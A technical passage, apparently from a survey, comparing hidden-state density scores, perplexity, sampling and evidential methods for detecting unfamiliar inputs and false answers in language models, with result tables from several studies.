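The obvious alternative is perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p over the output tokens, which is high when the model gives its own words low probability. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for separating BBC articles from four other sources. It omits a fifth dataset, ForumSum, which *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes as retracted.

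| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit stories | SAMSum (chats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Perplexity, 10 dropout runs | 49.7 | 77.4 | 97.6 | 95.6 |
| Input MD | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Input RMD | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Output MD | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Output RMD | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Classifier on output states | 98.9 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

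Perplexity was lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the familiar BBC articles, so it was worse than random guessing at detecting unfamiliar ones. Running the model ten times with dropout barely improved detection. The model summarized one article as "All images are copyrighted," although the article was about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police.

In translation, perplexity had an AUROC between 34% and 66% on nine sets of unfamiliar text. Input RMD reached 80% to 97% on eight of them but only 39% on legal texts. Legal texts share more single words with the training data than any other set, including the held-out familiar one. Failing to flag them did no harm because the model translated them best. Their average quality was 0.78 on BLEURT, an automatic score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the held-out familiar text.

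The classifier in the last row is a logistic regression trained to separate the reference texts from the background. RMD would reduce to this classifier if the two Gaussians had the same covariance. The classifier detects unfamiliar articles best, but it gives CNN articles and chats similar scores. RMD places CNN articles between BBC articles and chats. This difference matters for deciding when to answer.

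### When to withhold the output

A summarizer trained on BBC articles may handle CNN articles well enough, so a developer may not want to reject every unfamiliar input. The alternative is to withhold only the outputs likely to be poor, which Ren and colleagues call selective generation. To measure output quality, they asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources and scored the translations with BLEURT.

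Kendall's τ measures how well each score ranks outputs by quality. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table uses output RMD for summaries and input RMD for translations. The last row gives results for a separate model built to judge outputs.

| Score | BBC summaries | Summaries from all sources | Familiar translations | All translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
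| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of the two ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Separate quality model | 0.337 | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.336 |

On familiar articles, perplexity is informative and RMD is barely so. On chats, perplexity's τ drops to 0.068, while RMD's reaches 0.314. Adding the ranks of the two scores, as HUQ does for text classifiers, gives a score that works on the mixture. Part of RMD's high τ on all sources reflects differences between the sources, since RMD separates BBC articles from chats almost perfectly, and the average rating was 3.5 out of 5 for BBC summaries and 1.9 for chat summaries.

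With the combined score, the system withholds summaries of chats and Reddit stories first and keeps nearly all the BBC and CNN summaries until it has withheld about 30% of the total. The overall gain over perplexity is modest, with the area under the curve of human-rated quality against the share withheld rising from 0.458 to 0.478.

A better detector of unfamiliar text is not always better at this task. The classifier on output states had the highest AUROCs on both news sources, but its τ across all summaries was 0.213, well below perplexity's. The translation model also did better on one set of unfamiliar news (BLEURT 0.73) than on familiar text, although input RMD separated the two with an AUROC of 80%. Darrin and Piantanida (2023) likewise found in *RainProof* that detectors can discard inputs that the model handles well and keep ones that it handles badly.

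### Density against ensembles

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance without a background distribution on more tasks and compared it with ensembles. They used mBART for translation into German and Russian, BART for summarizing four kinds of text, and a small T5 for question answering. The unfamiliar inputs came from other datasets or languages, or were familiar texts with their tokens shuffled.

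The table gives some of their AUROCs, in percent. The Mahalanobis distance uses the encoder's states, and the ensemble score is the total entropy over whole output sequences.

| Task and unfamiliar input | Mahalanobis | Sequence probability | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translator, French text | 92 | 37 | 36 |
| English–German translator, shuffled text | 100 | 58 | 58 |
| English–Russian translator, French text | 74 | 87 | 88 |
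| English–Russian translator, Reddit comments | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| Movie-review summarizer, BBC articles | 100 | 23 | 19 |
| BBC summarizer, movie reviews | 87 | 76 | 76 |
| English question answering, Russian questions | 100 | 41 | 2 |

The German translator often copied French sentences to its output and assigned the copies high probabilities, because copying is easy to predict. The T5 model answered a Russian question about the capital of Romania with meaningless syllables, and the ensemble score ranked such answers among the most certain.

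The Russian translator is the exception. Density scored 14 points below sequence probability there on French text and 7 points below on Reddit comments, though Vazhentsev and colleagues call it "slightly" worse. Sequence probability also beat the Mahalanobis distance on transcripts of read speech (97% against 86%). Robust density estimation reached 100% on those transcripts but was less reliable elsewhere. With BBC articles as the familiar text, its encoder version scored 58% to 83%, compared with 87% to 100% for the Mahalanobis distance. This fits the earlier concern that the PCA step in robust density estimation can discard the directions in which unfamiliar text stands out.

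Measuring density takes much less time than running an ensemble. In one translation test, generating the outputs took 150 seconds, and computing the Mahalanobis distances added at most 2 seconds. Repeated dropout runs took 4,110 seconds in total, and the ensemble took 9,533.

### What averaging hides

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarization tests with the same model and datasets, and some results changed a lot. Output MD on CNN/Daily Mail had an AUROC of 62.7%, compared with 94.4% in the earlier study, possibly because they appear to fit the output Gaussian to model-generated summaries, while the earlier study used human-written ones. In translation, perplexity's AUROC for text about computing was 91%, compared with 34% before, although both studies trained a transformer of the same design on the same dataset. Hofmann and colleagues attribute perplexity's strength in translation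 to the source sentence, which leaves little freedom in the output. That would apply equally to the earlier study, so the difference more likely comes from the training, and perplexity does not always fail at this task.

They also argue that averaging a text's hidden states discards useful information. Suppose that every familiar text has two tokens with hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has two with (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can tell them apart.

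Their method, AP-OOD, starts by writing the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions w_j:

MD = Σⱼ (w_j · z̄ − w_j · μ)²

It then replaces the plain average z̄ with a weighted one for each direction. A token's weight is proportional to exp(β w_j · z), so tokens that point along w_j count more. With β = 0, the weights are equal and the method reduces to the ordinary distance. In the example, with direction (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens have projections of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average is 1.93. The unfamiliar tokens both have a projection of 0, so their average is 0. The squared difference between the two averages is 3.7, so the two kinds of text are now distinguishable.

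AP-OOD learns its directions from familiar text alone and keeps the language model frozen. On input states, it raised the AUROC for CNN/Daily Mail from 69.0% to 97.5%. The average gain in translation was much smaller, from 71.0% to 74.8%.

### Unfamiliar compared with what?

The BBC summarizer has a clear domain because its developers chose the articles for fine-tuning. A general-purpose language model's training data includes news, chats, legal texts and Reddit, so all the "unfamiliar" sources in the experiments above would probably resemble some of it.

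The relative distance is also less useful when the reference set is similar to the background, as when the reference set is a sample of the pre-training corpus and the background is C4, because the subtraction then cancels almost all of the distance. Suppose a text lies at 5 in some direction where both Gaussians have a mean of 0 and the background has a variance of 25. If the reference set has a variance of 1, the RMD is 25 − 1 = 24. If it has a variance of 24, the RMD is 1.04 − 1 = 0.04. If the two Gaussians are identical, every text scores zero.

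Ren and colleagues tested how much the choice of background corpus matters by replacing ParaCrawl with sentences from C4. The AUROC of input RMD changed by at most 5 points on every set except legal texts, where it fell from 39% to 27%. But both corpora are broad collections of web text, and the reference set was much narrower than either, so the test doesn't cover a reference set as broad as its background.

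RMD still makes sense if the reference set contains the texts a system is meant to handle. Suppose a bank builds an assistant on a general model and uses its customers' messages as the reference. A chemistry question would get a high score even if the model could answer it perfectly. A question about an account fee introduced last week would get a low score because it resembles the other messages, even though the model has no information about the fee. The score therefore indicates whether a request fits the intended use, not whether the model can answer it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which applies RMD to large language models with C4 as the background, also advises treating the scores as a measure of familiarity rather than confidence in the response.

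Testing for text that is absent from the training data is difficult. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the training data are often proprietary and very broad, and that training in several phases makes it unclear which data define "familiar". *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of machine-written children's stories that should contain no typos, and adding typos to the test inputs.

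### Length and spread in current decoder models

Decoder-only models have no separate encoder, so a developer would average the hidden states of the prompt instead. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on these models but didn't test it. Hofmann and colleagues report success with AP-OOD on Pythia-160M, which is very small by current standards. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested distance scores on five decoder models with 360 million to 4 billion weights, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, and found two serious problems.

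Differences in text length can account for most of a score's apparent ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. One score, adapted from a method for generated answers, detected spam messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but this fell to 53.0% when the comparison included only spam and normal messages of similar length. The same restriction lowered the AUROC for jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, from 83.6% to 45.5%.

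Averaging hidden states probably makes distance depend on text length. If tokens varied independently, an average over 25 tokens would have 16 times the variance of an average over 400. With 512 features and a reference set of 400-token texts, an ordinary 25-token text would then have an average squared distance of 16 × 512 = 8,192, compared with 512 for an ordinary 400-token text. Real tokens depend on each other, so the effect is smaller, but short texts will still tend to look unfamiliar and long ones too familiar. Length may also have improved some results in the summarization tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, where BBC articles average 455 tokens and emails 166. Length can't explain their results on shuffled text, which has the same number of words as the original.

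Even when texts are matched for length, a distance score can rank unusual inputs as more familiar than ordinary ones. Saghir measured Mahalanobis distance from non-toxic text, using nine features that summarize how hidden states change from layer to layer. On held-out tweets, this distance ranked hate speech as slightly more familiar than ordinary text, with an AUROC of 44.4%. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 64.4%, so the features contained useful information, but the distance score ranked the two classes in the wrong order.

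The centre of the hateful tweets was further from the reference, but the tweets also formed a tighter group. The average squared distance of a group is the squared distance of its centre plus a term for its spread. If nine features each have a variance of 1 in the reference, ordinary texts have an average squared distance of 9. A group whose centre is one standard deviation away and whose variance is 0.8 in every feature averages 1 + 7.2 = 8.2, so it looks more familiar. Artificially giving the hateful group the same spread as the ordinary one raised the AUROC to 54.5%. The same adjustment lowered the AUROC for spam from 74.2% to 63.6%, because spam's larger spread had made it easier to detect.

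The reversal also appeared with ironic tweets and another set of toxic comments, while detection of jailbreaks and spam was mostly better than chance. *Trust The Typical* (2026), by contrast, reports that a Mahalanobis distance from benign prompts separates toxic text well. The two studies use different features and data, so a distance score for harmful text needs testing on the model and kind of text it will be used with. Neither Saghir nor Hofmann and colleagues tested a model as large as those behind current commercial chatbots.

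### Setting up a detector

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who wants to detect requests outside a system's intended use.

1. Collect reference texts that the system should handle, in the format the model will receive. Large training sets may not be necessary in full, since *TrustMix* used only 1% of its Amazon text data. The number of features sets the minimum. For Gaussian data with 4,096 features, 5,000 texts would make the average squared distance of new familiar texts 5.5 times too large, and about 41,000 would keep the error near 11%. With fewer, apply shrinkage.
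2. Start with the average of the last layer's states over the input tokens. If a few realistic examples of unsupported requests are available, compare this with distances from several middle layers, and keep other examples for the final test.
3. Subtract a background distance only if the background is clearly broader than the reference set.
4. Set the threshold on familiar texts that played no part in fitting the Gaussian. With 1,000 such texts, using the 50th-highest score as the threshold rejects about 5% of ordinary requests.
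5. Divide the test texts into bins by length and compare familiar and unfamiliar texts in equal numbers within each bin. If the AUROC drops sharply, the detector mostly measures length. If familiar texts of some lengths trigger too many false alarms, set a separate threshold for each bin.
6. Check that unsupported requests really score higher than supported ones. An AUROC well below 50% means that the distance ranks them backwards, and reversing the score afterwards requires labelled examples and a fresh test set.
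7. If the aim is to withhold poor answers, combine the ranks of the distance and the perplexity, and test the combination against ratings of the answers.

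## Can hidden-state density reveal false answers?

A distance score can flag a request that a system was never meant to handle. Users also want to know whether the answer to an ordinary request is false, but familiarity is often a poor guide to truth. Many texts repeat the misconception that Napoleon was unusually short, so a model that repeats it probably produces hidden states close to those of its other answers about famous people. Few texts mention that the element hafnium is named after the Latin name for Copenhagen. A correct answer about hafnium may therefore produce more unusual hidden states, in which case a distance score would flag it and pass the false answer about Napoleon.

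The model also generates both true and false answers from its own distribution, so a false answer need not look atypical. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* offers this as a plausible reason why density scores miss hallucinations, which are statements that neither the supplied text nor the model's training data support.

Even if hidden states differ between true and false answers, random variation in other directions may hide the difference, as it did for ambiguous comments. If hidden states are Gaussian with 4,096 features, and false answers differ from true ones by two standard deviations along one direction, the distance would detect false answers with an AUROC of 0.51. A classifier that had learned that direction from labelled examples would reach 0.92.

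### One distance per answer

Vashurin and colleagues tested density scores on text generated by Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over the generated tokens and used 1,000 training examples from each dataset to fit the distributions.

They graded each score with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The system rejects answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and the PRR measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves. A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, random rejection has a PRR of 0, and a negative PRR means the ranking is worse than random. Suppose two of four answers are right, and a score orders them wrong, right, wrong, right from most to least uncertain. After zero, one, two and three rejections, the share of remaining answers that are right is 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1, which averages 0.667. The average is 0.792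 for a perfect ranking and 0.500 for random rejection, so the PRR is (0.667 − 0.500)/(0.792 − 0.500) = 0.57.

The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, and perplexity corrects it for length. The two sampling methods, semantic entropy and SAR, generate several answers. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. SAR gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning and to answers that resemble the other samples.

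| Score | CoQA (questions on a text) | TriviaQA (trivia) | MMLU (multiple choice) | GSM8k (school maths) | XSum (news summaries) | German–English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Perplexity | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| SAR | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
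| Mahalanobis distance (MD) | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Relative MD | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| HUQ with MD | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.35 | 0.49 |

MD and relative MD were no better than random rejection on three of the four question sets. On trivia they were worse than random, so the answers closest to the reference were somewhat more likely to be wrong. They did better than random on GSM8k, perhaps because its worked solutions follow a common format and a solution that goes wrong stands out, but sequence probability did better still. The results for Stable LM show the same pattern.

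HUQ, which combines the ranks of a distance score and a probability score, looks much stronger, but mostly because of the probability score. On TriviaQA and MMLU, its PRR matched perplexity's to two decimals with both models. The distance helped on GSM8k, where HUQ had a PRR of 0.48 against perplexity's 0.31 with Mistral, and 0.50 against 0.43 with Stable LM, the best result of any method for that model. On news summaries, HUQ did worse than either the distance or perplexity alone.

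The test may somewhat understate how well the distances work. Mistral 7B has 4,096 features, so a covariance estimated from 1,000 reference answers cannot be inverted without a correction. Robust density estimation reduces the number of features first. Its average PRR over the four question sets was 0.14, better than MD's 0.04 but far below sequence probability's 0.48.

### Against labelled hallucinations

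*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compares 46 uncertainty scores with hallucination labels, whereas Vashurin and colleagues measured the quality of answers in general. It tests three older chat models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B) on four tasks each. MD and relative MD were each among the five worst scores in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and robust density estimation was among the five worst in seven.

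The choice of reference may have made this worse. The density scores used each task's training examples as the reference, apparently without filtering out wrong answers. Llama 2 7B got 1,637 of the 1,767 short factual answers in the evaluation wrong. If it did as badly on the training questions, more than 90% of the reference answers were false, and a correct answer could be unusual by comparison.

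Neither of the hybrid scores, HUQ with MD and HUQ with relative MD, was among the seven scores with the highest average AUROC. Both versions weight perplexity and the distance equally, and perplexity ranked answers backwards on two of the four tasks. The table shows the AUROC of perplexity and several alternatives, in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Score | Unsupported by supplied text | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Questions about things that don't exist |
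|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 64 | 71 | 56 | 67 |
| Perplexity | 44 | 64 | 57 | 43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 61 | 72 | 62 | 73 |
| AttentionScore | 69 | 59 | 47 | 72 |
| RAUQ | 44 | 68 | 56 | 44 |
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 42 | 68 | 54 | 58 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 69 | 61 | 49 | 70 |

All the methods except semantic entropy need only one generated answer. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) uses a separate language-inference model to find which of the most likely alternatives to each token preserve the meaning, then measures their share of the alternatives' total probability. AttentionScore and RAUQ use the network's internal computations instead of a reference set. AttentionScore sums how little each token in the prompt and answer attends to itself in the middle layer. RAUQ combines each token's probability with its attention to the previous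 token, so that low confidence early in an answer carries over to later tokens.

AttentionScore did well on two tasks, but it grows with the number of tokens, and counting the tokens in the answer did about as well on both. RAUQ was useful for short factual answers but performed below chance on two other tasks. Looking inside the network therefore does not by itself solve the problem with density scores. CCP was the most consistent of the single-answer scores.

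### A distance for every token and layer

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, changed the distance and added training on correctness labels. Their method needs a set of prompts with the model's answers and a quality score for each. On five of their datasets, an answer counts as correct if it matches the reference exactly. On the others, it must score above 0.3 on AlignScore, a model that rates how well one text supports another. The method then has six steps:

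1. Split the training answers into two parts.
2. From the first part, keep only the correct answers. For each layer, fit a mean and covariance to the hidden states of all their tokens.
3. For every answer in the second part, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each token at each layer, and average it over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
4. Reduce these numbers to ten with principal component analysis, because the distances at different layers are highly correlated and a regression on all of them could overfit.
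5. Train a linear regression to predict the negative of the quality score from the ten numbers. The probability of the answer can serve as an eleventh input.
6. Fit the means and covariances again, now using both parts of the training data.

The relative version also subtracts the distance to a background distribution, fitted to tokens that the model generates for other prompts.

The regression needs the second part of the data because distances are too small for the examples that the Gaussian was fitted to.

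Averaging token distances preserves some information that averaging hidden states loses. Suppose two tokens have values of 3 and −3 on a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Their average is 0, so an answer-level distance would be 0, but the average of their squared distances is 9. A token-level fit also has far more reference points, since a correct answer of 100 tokens supplies 100 hidden states instead of one. Short answers can still supply too little data. A thousand correct answers of four tokens each supply 4,000 hidden states, fewer than the 4,096 features of Llama 3.1 8B.

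Without the regression, whole-answer distances again had PRRs near or below zero on most datasets, even when Vazhentsev and colleagues tried earlier layers. Token-level distances did better on every dataset except SAMSum, and usually worked best in the middle layers. Keeping only correct answers in the reference helped consistently, raising the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets. Correctness labels therefore account for part of the improvement even before the regression uses them.

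The complete method adds 5% to 8% to the time it takes to generate an answer, while the sampling methods add 315% to 700%. On most datasets, training on 200 to 500 examples gave results only slightly worse than training on 2,000 to 5,000.

### Distance or supervision?

The regression can give a layer's distance a negative weight, treating it as a sign of correctness, if correct answers tend to lie further out at that layer. Its output is therefore no longer a density score in the earlier sense. Any hidden-state method trained on the same labels might perform as well. The natural control is SAPLMA, which trains a small neural network to predict correctness directly from a middle layer's hidden state.

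The table compares them for Llama 3.1 8B, with each method trained and tested on the same dataset. The values are PRRs based on accuracy for MMLU and GSM8k and on AlignScore for the other datasets. The distance regression uses relative distances.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | SAR (five samples) | SAPLMA | Distance regression | Distance regression with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
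| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| CoQA | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| XSum | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
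| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| GSM8k | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Using distances instead of raw hidden states raised the PRR by 0.04 on average, and adding the answer's probability raised it by another 0.09. The distance regression beat SAPLMA on eight of the eleven datasets, so the distances seem to help, but the comparison can't isolate their effect. The regression combines all the layers into ten inputs, while SAPLMA uses one layer with thousands of inputs, which makes overfitting more likely with a few thousand examples. A fairer control would train SAPLMA's network on several layers, compress its inputs and add the probability. Without that control, the 0.44 in the last column is evidence for combining supervision with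 probability, and weaker evidence for using distances.

### When the task changes

Developers rarely have correctness labels for every task their users bring. To simulate a task without labels, Vazhentsev and colleagues left out one dataset at a time and trained on 400 examples from each of the others. The table shows PRRs averaged over the five held-out datasets (SAMSum, MedQUAD, TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU).

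| Score | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (no training) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| SAPLMA | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Distance regression with probability | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HUQ of distance regression and probability | 0.47 | 0.46 |

SAPLMA became almost useless. The distance regression with probability also did worse, and its PRR on TruthfulQA fell to 0.12, compared with 0.28 for probability alone.

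HUQ seems to transfer almost perfectly, but its average depends heavily on MMLU, where its PRR was 0.77 after training on the other datasets and 0.61 after training on MMLU itself. Vazhentsev and colleagues take the MMLU result as a sign that HUQ could generalize broadly, since the training data contained none of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, but one dataset with such an odd result is weak evidence. On SAMSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, HUQ's PRR was within about 0.01 of sequence probability's, so there it did little more than rely on the probability. It improved on probability for SciQ (0.64 against 0.58).

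Both distance methods in this test include the answer's probability, which needs no training, but SAPLMA doesn't include it. The results therefore don't show how well the distance regression transfers by itself.

### Knowledge questions

For short factual answers, sequence probability is a better starting point than distance. On TriviaQA, the distance regression alone scored far below probability, and adding it to probability raised the PRR by only 0.015. Sampling several answers gained slightly more but took several times the computation. Probability-based scores also did better on the labels for short factual answers in the 2026 comparison, with AUROCs of 71% for sequence probability and 72% for CCP.

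Distances contribute more on multiple-choice questions, where the regression with probability doubled the PRR of probability alone. A multiple-choice answer is only a few tokens long, so its hidden states mostly reflect the question. The regression may have learned which subjects or kinds of question Llama gets wrong. That would help someone who runs the system on the same mix of questions, but it is closer to predicting difficulty than to recognizing a false statement. Factoscope, a neural network that also uses changes in token probabilities from layer to layer, did well on multiple-choice questions too, with a PRR of 0.73, but its PRR on TriviaQA was −0.05.

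TruthfulQA tests the misconception problem most directly, because its questions invite popular false answers. None of the scores in the table did well on it. The distance regression reached 0.25, about the same as probability at 0.28. Combining them reached 0.35, which is still less than half of the possible improvement over random rejection.

### Summaries

Sequence probability is unreliable for summaries, so other scores have more room to improve on it. On XSum, probability was worse than random rejection for Llama 3.1 8B, while the distance regression reached a PRR of 0.18. On CNN/Daily Mail, however, the distance regression was no better than random, and perplexity had the best PRR of the methods tested, at 0.24. Both datasets consist of news articles, and the method had labels for both, but its success on XSum did not carry over to CNN/Daily Mail.

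Sampling did better in Vashurin and colleagues' test on XSum, where semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.28 for Mistral and 0.30 for Stable LM. But sampling measures whether the model's summaries agree with each other, and they can agree on a detail the article doesn't support. In the 2026 comparison, human annotators marked unsupported statements in summaries, answers based on supplied passages and text written from structured data. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 42% there, below the 50% expected by chance.

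Output length matters for these tasks too. With Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of outputs contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Counting tokens detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 75% over all outputs but only 54% to 57% within each fifth. As with spam detection, a score can therefore look good just by tracking length. AttentionScore partly passed the check within fifths, where its AUROC for the same model ranged from 50% to 77%.

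Distance is more useful when a summarizer works outside its usual domain, as in the earlier tests of the BBC summarizer.

### Long answers

Sequence probability works less well on longer answers. When Vashurin and colleagues grouped all outputs by length, the PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those longer than 210. The PRR of HUQ with MD fell from 0.63 to 0.10, and that of plain MD was negative in every group of outputs longer than two characters. The best sampling methods still had a PRR above 0.6 for the longest outputs.

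Trained scores did much better on long answers to medical questions and maths problems. The distance regression with probability beat sequence probability by 0.21 on PubMedQA, 0.22 on MedQUAD and 0.26 on GSM8k. SAPLMA, an ordinary classifier trained on labelled answers, achieved about 60% to 80% of each gain without using distances or probabilities. These gains came from trained scores, so they don't support using an untrained distance for long answers.

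A long answer can also contain both true and false claims, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't identify which ones to check. Vazhentsev and colleagues scored individual claims in texts written by Mistral 7B. The distance regression detected false claims with an AUROC of 64.7%, well above the SAPLMA classifier (48.9%) and slightly above the probability of the claim's tokens (62.0%), but below CCP (71.6%). Combining the distance regression with CCP through HUQ raised the AUROC to 75.0%, only 3.4 points above CCP alone.

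The 2026 comparison is less encouraging about whole long answers. It had language models write about Wikipedia topics and counted how many of their claims Wikipedia supported. CCP reached an AUROC of 62% at detecting poor answers, and sequence probability reached 56%. The strongest sampling method also reached about 62%. Neither study tested a model with more than 13 billion weights, so their results may not hold for the much larger models behind current commercial chatbots.

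## Can a language model be trained to report how much evidence it has?

Density scores need reference texts, and the versions that predict whether an answer is true also need labelled answers. An evidential language model would need neither at prediction time. It would output a Dirichlet distribution over the possible next tokens or answers, and its concentration would indicate how much evidence supports the prediction.

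A large vocabulary makes this difficult. Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, proves that the usual minimum of 1 for each Dirichlet parameter ties the sharpness of a prediction to its concentration S. With K options, the highest predicted probability satisfies

p_max ≤ 1 − (K − 1)/S

because the other K − 1 options together get at least (K − 1)/S of the probability. The table shows the concentration that a top probability of 0.99 requires, and the probability that a model would give an outcome after observing it 1,000 times in a row.

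| Options | Concentration needed for 0.99 | Probability after 1,000 identical observations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 answer letters | 300 | 0.997 |
| 48 characters | 4,700 | 0.955 |
| 128,000 tokens | 12.8 million | 0.008 |

The same bound limits the vacuity, K/S, to about 1 − p_max when the vocabulary is large. A model that is 99% sure of the next token therefore has a vacuity of at most about 0.01, even if little training text supports the prediction. It cannot represent a confident prediction based on little evidence, which is where a separate measure of evidence would help most.

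Wang avoids the bound by having the network predict the probabilities and the concentration separately. Most studies avoid it by allowing only a few answers. Chun and colleagues, for example, restrict the output of Llama-3.1-8B to the letters A, B, C and D. They say a large vocabulary could confound the results, and the bound is a more specific reason. With four letters, the three wrong answers have a combined minimum of only 3 units, which a modest amount of evidence outweighs.

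### Fine-tuning on answer letters

The most direct approach is to fine-tune the model on multiple-choice questions with an evidential loss. The usual loss sets no limit on the evidence for the correct answer, which can make the model overconfident. IB-EDL, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this with an information bottleneck, a penalty on the amount of information that an internal representation keeps about the input. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) gives its objective as

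squared-error term + β · information term

In the usual form of such a bottleneck, the network outputs a mean and a spread for each internal value and adds Gaussian noise of that spread. The training loss includes a penalty equal to the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian. This penalty is 4.5 for a value with a mean of 3 and a spread of 1, and 450 for one with a mean of 30 and the same spread. Training therefore favors large values, and the large evidence they produce, only if they reduce the squared error by more than they increase the penalty.

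*Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) uses IB-EDL as a baseline. The paper's implementation draws 20 noise samples per training example but turns the noise off for predictions, so each prediction takes one pass. It also sets the weight of the usual KL penalty on the Dirichlet to zero, since the bottleneck already limits the evidence, and tunes β separately for every model and dataset. How much evidence the model reports therefore still depends on a setting the experimenter chooses, as it did with the penalty weight λ.

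Chun and colleagues tested several evidential methods on reading-comprehension questions from RACE and science questions from OpenBookQA. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on each training set in the ordinary way, then adapted it with each method on the validation questions. The table gives accuracy and the AUPR for separating correct answers from wrong ones, both in percent. A random ranking would have an AUPR about equal to the accuracy.

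| Method | RACE: accuracy | RACE: top probability | RACE: concentration | OpenBookQA: accuracy | OpenBookQA: top probability | OpenBookQA: concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.5 | 97.1 | – | 87.1 | 96.9 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 89.7 | 96.9 | – | 86.4 | 97.2 | – |
| Evidential fine-tuning | 84.9 | 91.7 | 87.9 | 80.3 | 85.6 | 76.7 |
| IB-EDL | 86.0 | 96.2 | 92.7 | 81.6 | 94.3 | 83.1 |
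| Evidential Transformation Network | 89.7 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 88.8 | 97.2 | 94.6 |

Direct evidential fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on RACE and 6.8 points on OpenBookQA. Its concentration also predicted errors poorly. On OpenBookQA, its AUPR was 76.7%, below the 80.3% expected from a random ranking, and IB-EDL's concentration was only slightly better than chance.

These tests may understate IB-EDL, because Chun and colleagues adapted an already trained model on a small validation set instead of using the full training set, and they suspect this led the methods to overfit. They also tested a Laplace approximation, which the table omits. Its AUPR on RACE is 65.0%, but even the worst possible ranking would reach about 72% at its accuracy, so something probably went wrong with that baseline.

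### Rescaling the logits of a finished model

The last row of the table is the method that Chun and colleagues propose, the Evidential Transformation Network (ETN). It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network that rescales its logits. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Run the question through the language model and keep the last hidden state and the logits z of the four letters.
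2. Feed the hidden state to the small network, which outputs a Gamma distribution over a positive scaling factor A.
3. Draw about ten values of A. For each one, compute the Dirichlet parameters as softplus(A·z) + b, where b is a prior that training also adjusts.
4. Average the resulting class probabilities.

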